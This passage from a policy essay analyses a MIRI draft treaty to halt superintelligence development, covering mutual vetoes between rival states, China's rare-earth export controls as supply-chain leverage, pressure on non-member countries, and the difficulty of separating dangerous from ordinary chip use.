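The draft makes deadlock less likely to protect a violator by having both countries collect their own intelligence and by letting members act on credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. But this also lets one rival decide that the other has cheated and attack it. The council would review a cyber or military attack to judge whether it was necessary and proportionate.

Mutual vetoes are most dangerous when one side thinks it is close to success. MIRI warns that a state may "dash for the finish line" if it expects to build superintelligence before others can stop it. Other states that have their own chips and doubt they can stop the project may then abandon the agreement and join the race. Fast, reliable ways to halt a project would make the arrangement more stable, as would keeping every holder's chip stocks small.

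### China's rare-earth controls

In 2025 China showed that a country targeted through one chokepoint can control another. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which go into strong magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In April it began requiring licences to export seven of them. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) describes how China widened the controls that October to cover products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long claimed similar power over foreign goods made with American chip technology.

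China suspended the wider controls for a year after trade talks, but kept the licences it had introduced in April. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months. It also extended a separate suspension of restrictions on gallium, germanium and other minerals until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Earlier in November it had threatened countermeasures over the new American rule on remote access to chips, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

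BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* argues that the mineral restrictions pressured the United States to soften its stance on chips. If so, China's counter-move was effective, but it worked against restraint because China used its minerals to get more AI chips. To restrain AI, China would have had to withhold the minerals until American companies stopped training large models, and the United States would have had to make the same demand of Chinese companies. Each government used its link in the supply chain to weaken the other's controls and left both sides' AI projects alone.

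The balance may not last either. Other countries could probably build refineries for these metals faster than China can replace ASML's most advanced machines, so China may lose its veto first. Both sides are also relying on short truces, and sustaining restraint for fifty years would take 300 consecutive two-month truces.

### States outside the agreement

Even if all the holders formed a coalition, some countries might not join. MIRI proposes first making membership attractive. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial work, and richer members would help poorer ones with technology and the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would get no advanced chips or chipmaking machines and could not sell their AI services to members. MIRI expects the chips they already own to wear out.

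Members would also have to bar their citizens from funding, teaching or assisting banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer work, partly to make them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

If an outsider still moved towards superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling the outsider's hardware. The draft permits narrow military strikes as a last resort. Members don't have to act against outsiders themselves, but they must assist reasonable measures or at least not impede them.

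A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and help to neutralise its chip clusters in the meantime. This would work for a government that wants to leave on good terms, but one that planned to race would be unlikely to give a year's warning or help to disable the chips it needed.

MIRI points to North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat states that seek dangerous technology, but both are uncomfortable precedents. North Korea has nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and attacks on Iran's programme left inspectors unable to account for its most sensitive uranium. MIRI's better argument is that most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. If those two agreed, few others could hold out for long. But countries outside the agreement would then live under rules they had never accepted, with bombing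 as the final penalty, and the two largest powers would be doing for AI some of what a world government would do.

### Separating the dangerous use from ordinary ones

A coalition is much easier to hold together if its members can refuse to supply an input for dangerous uses while still selling it for others. Suppose a producer has sales of $10 billion a year, of which 1 percent would go to a forbidden project. If it can recognise those orders, it loses $100 million in sales by refusing them, but if it can't and has to stop selling to a country that buys 30 percent of its output, it loses $3 billion. Each member must be more certain that the others are also giving up sales when its own losses are larger.

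Dallas argues in *Rethinking Export Controls* that nuclear technology had clearer boundaries than today's chips and AI. Inspectors can check uranium's enrichment level. This boundary is imperfect, because producing power-station fuel already takes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, but it is far better than any boundary for chips. Commercial firms develop chips and sell them mainly to other commercial firms, and the same chip can help design a drug or train a dangerous model.

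CoCom's list grew partly because its members couldn't separate civilian uses from military ones. Western companies equipped a Soviet truck factory on the Kama River, and officials considered the sales harmless until the factory's trucks carried soldiers into Afghanistan in 1979. The same problem now affects controls on China, whose government deliberately shares technology between civilian industry and the army. Some American politicians have concluded that the United States should stop selling China anything.

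Holders can sometimes separate permitted uses of an input from prohibited ones by supervising it instead of selling it outright. The town's shops could have a trained operator set off rockets over the lake, without letting customers take any home. MIRI's draft would similarly keep large clusters of chips in monitored buildings, where the coalition's technical body could approve special training runs for safety or medical purposes.

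The chokepoint only works if inspectors can tell what the chips are being used for. A training run for a medical model and one for a general model use the same hardware and much of the same mathematics, so inspectors would need to examine the code and data, which companies want to keep secret. If inspectors can't verify how a facility uses its chips, the draft requires the facility to shut down, even if all its customers are doing ordinary work.
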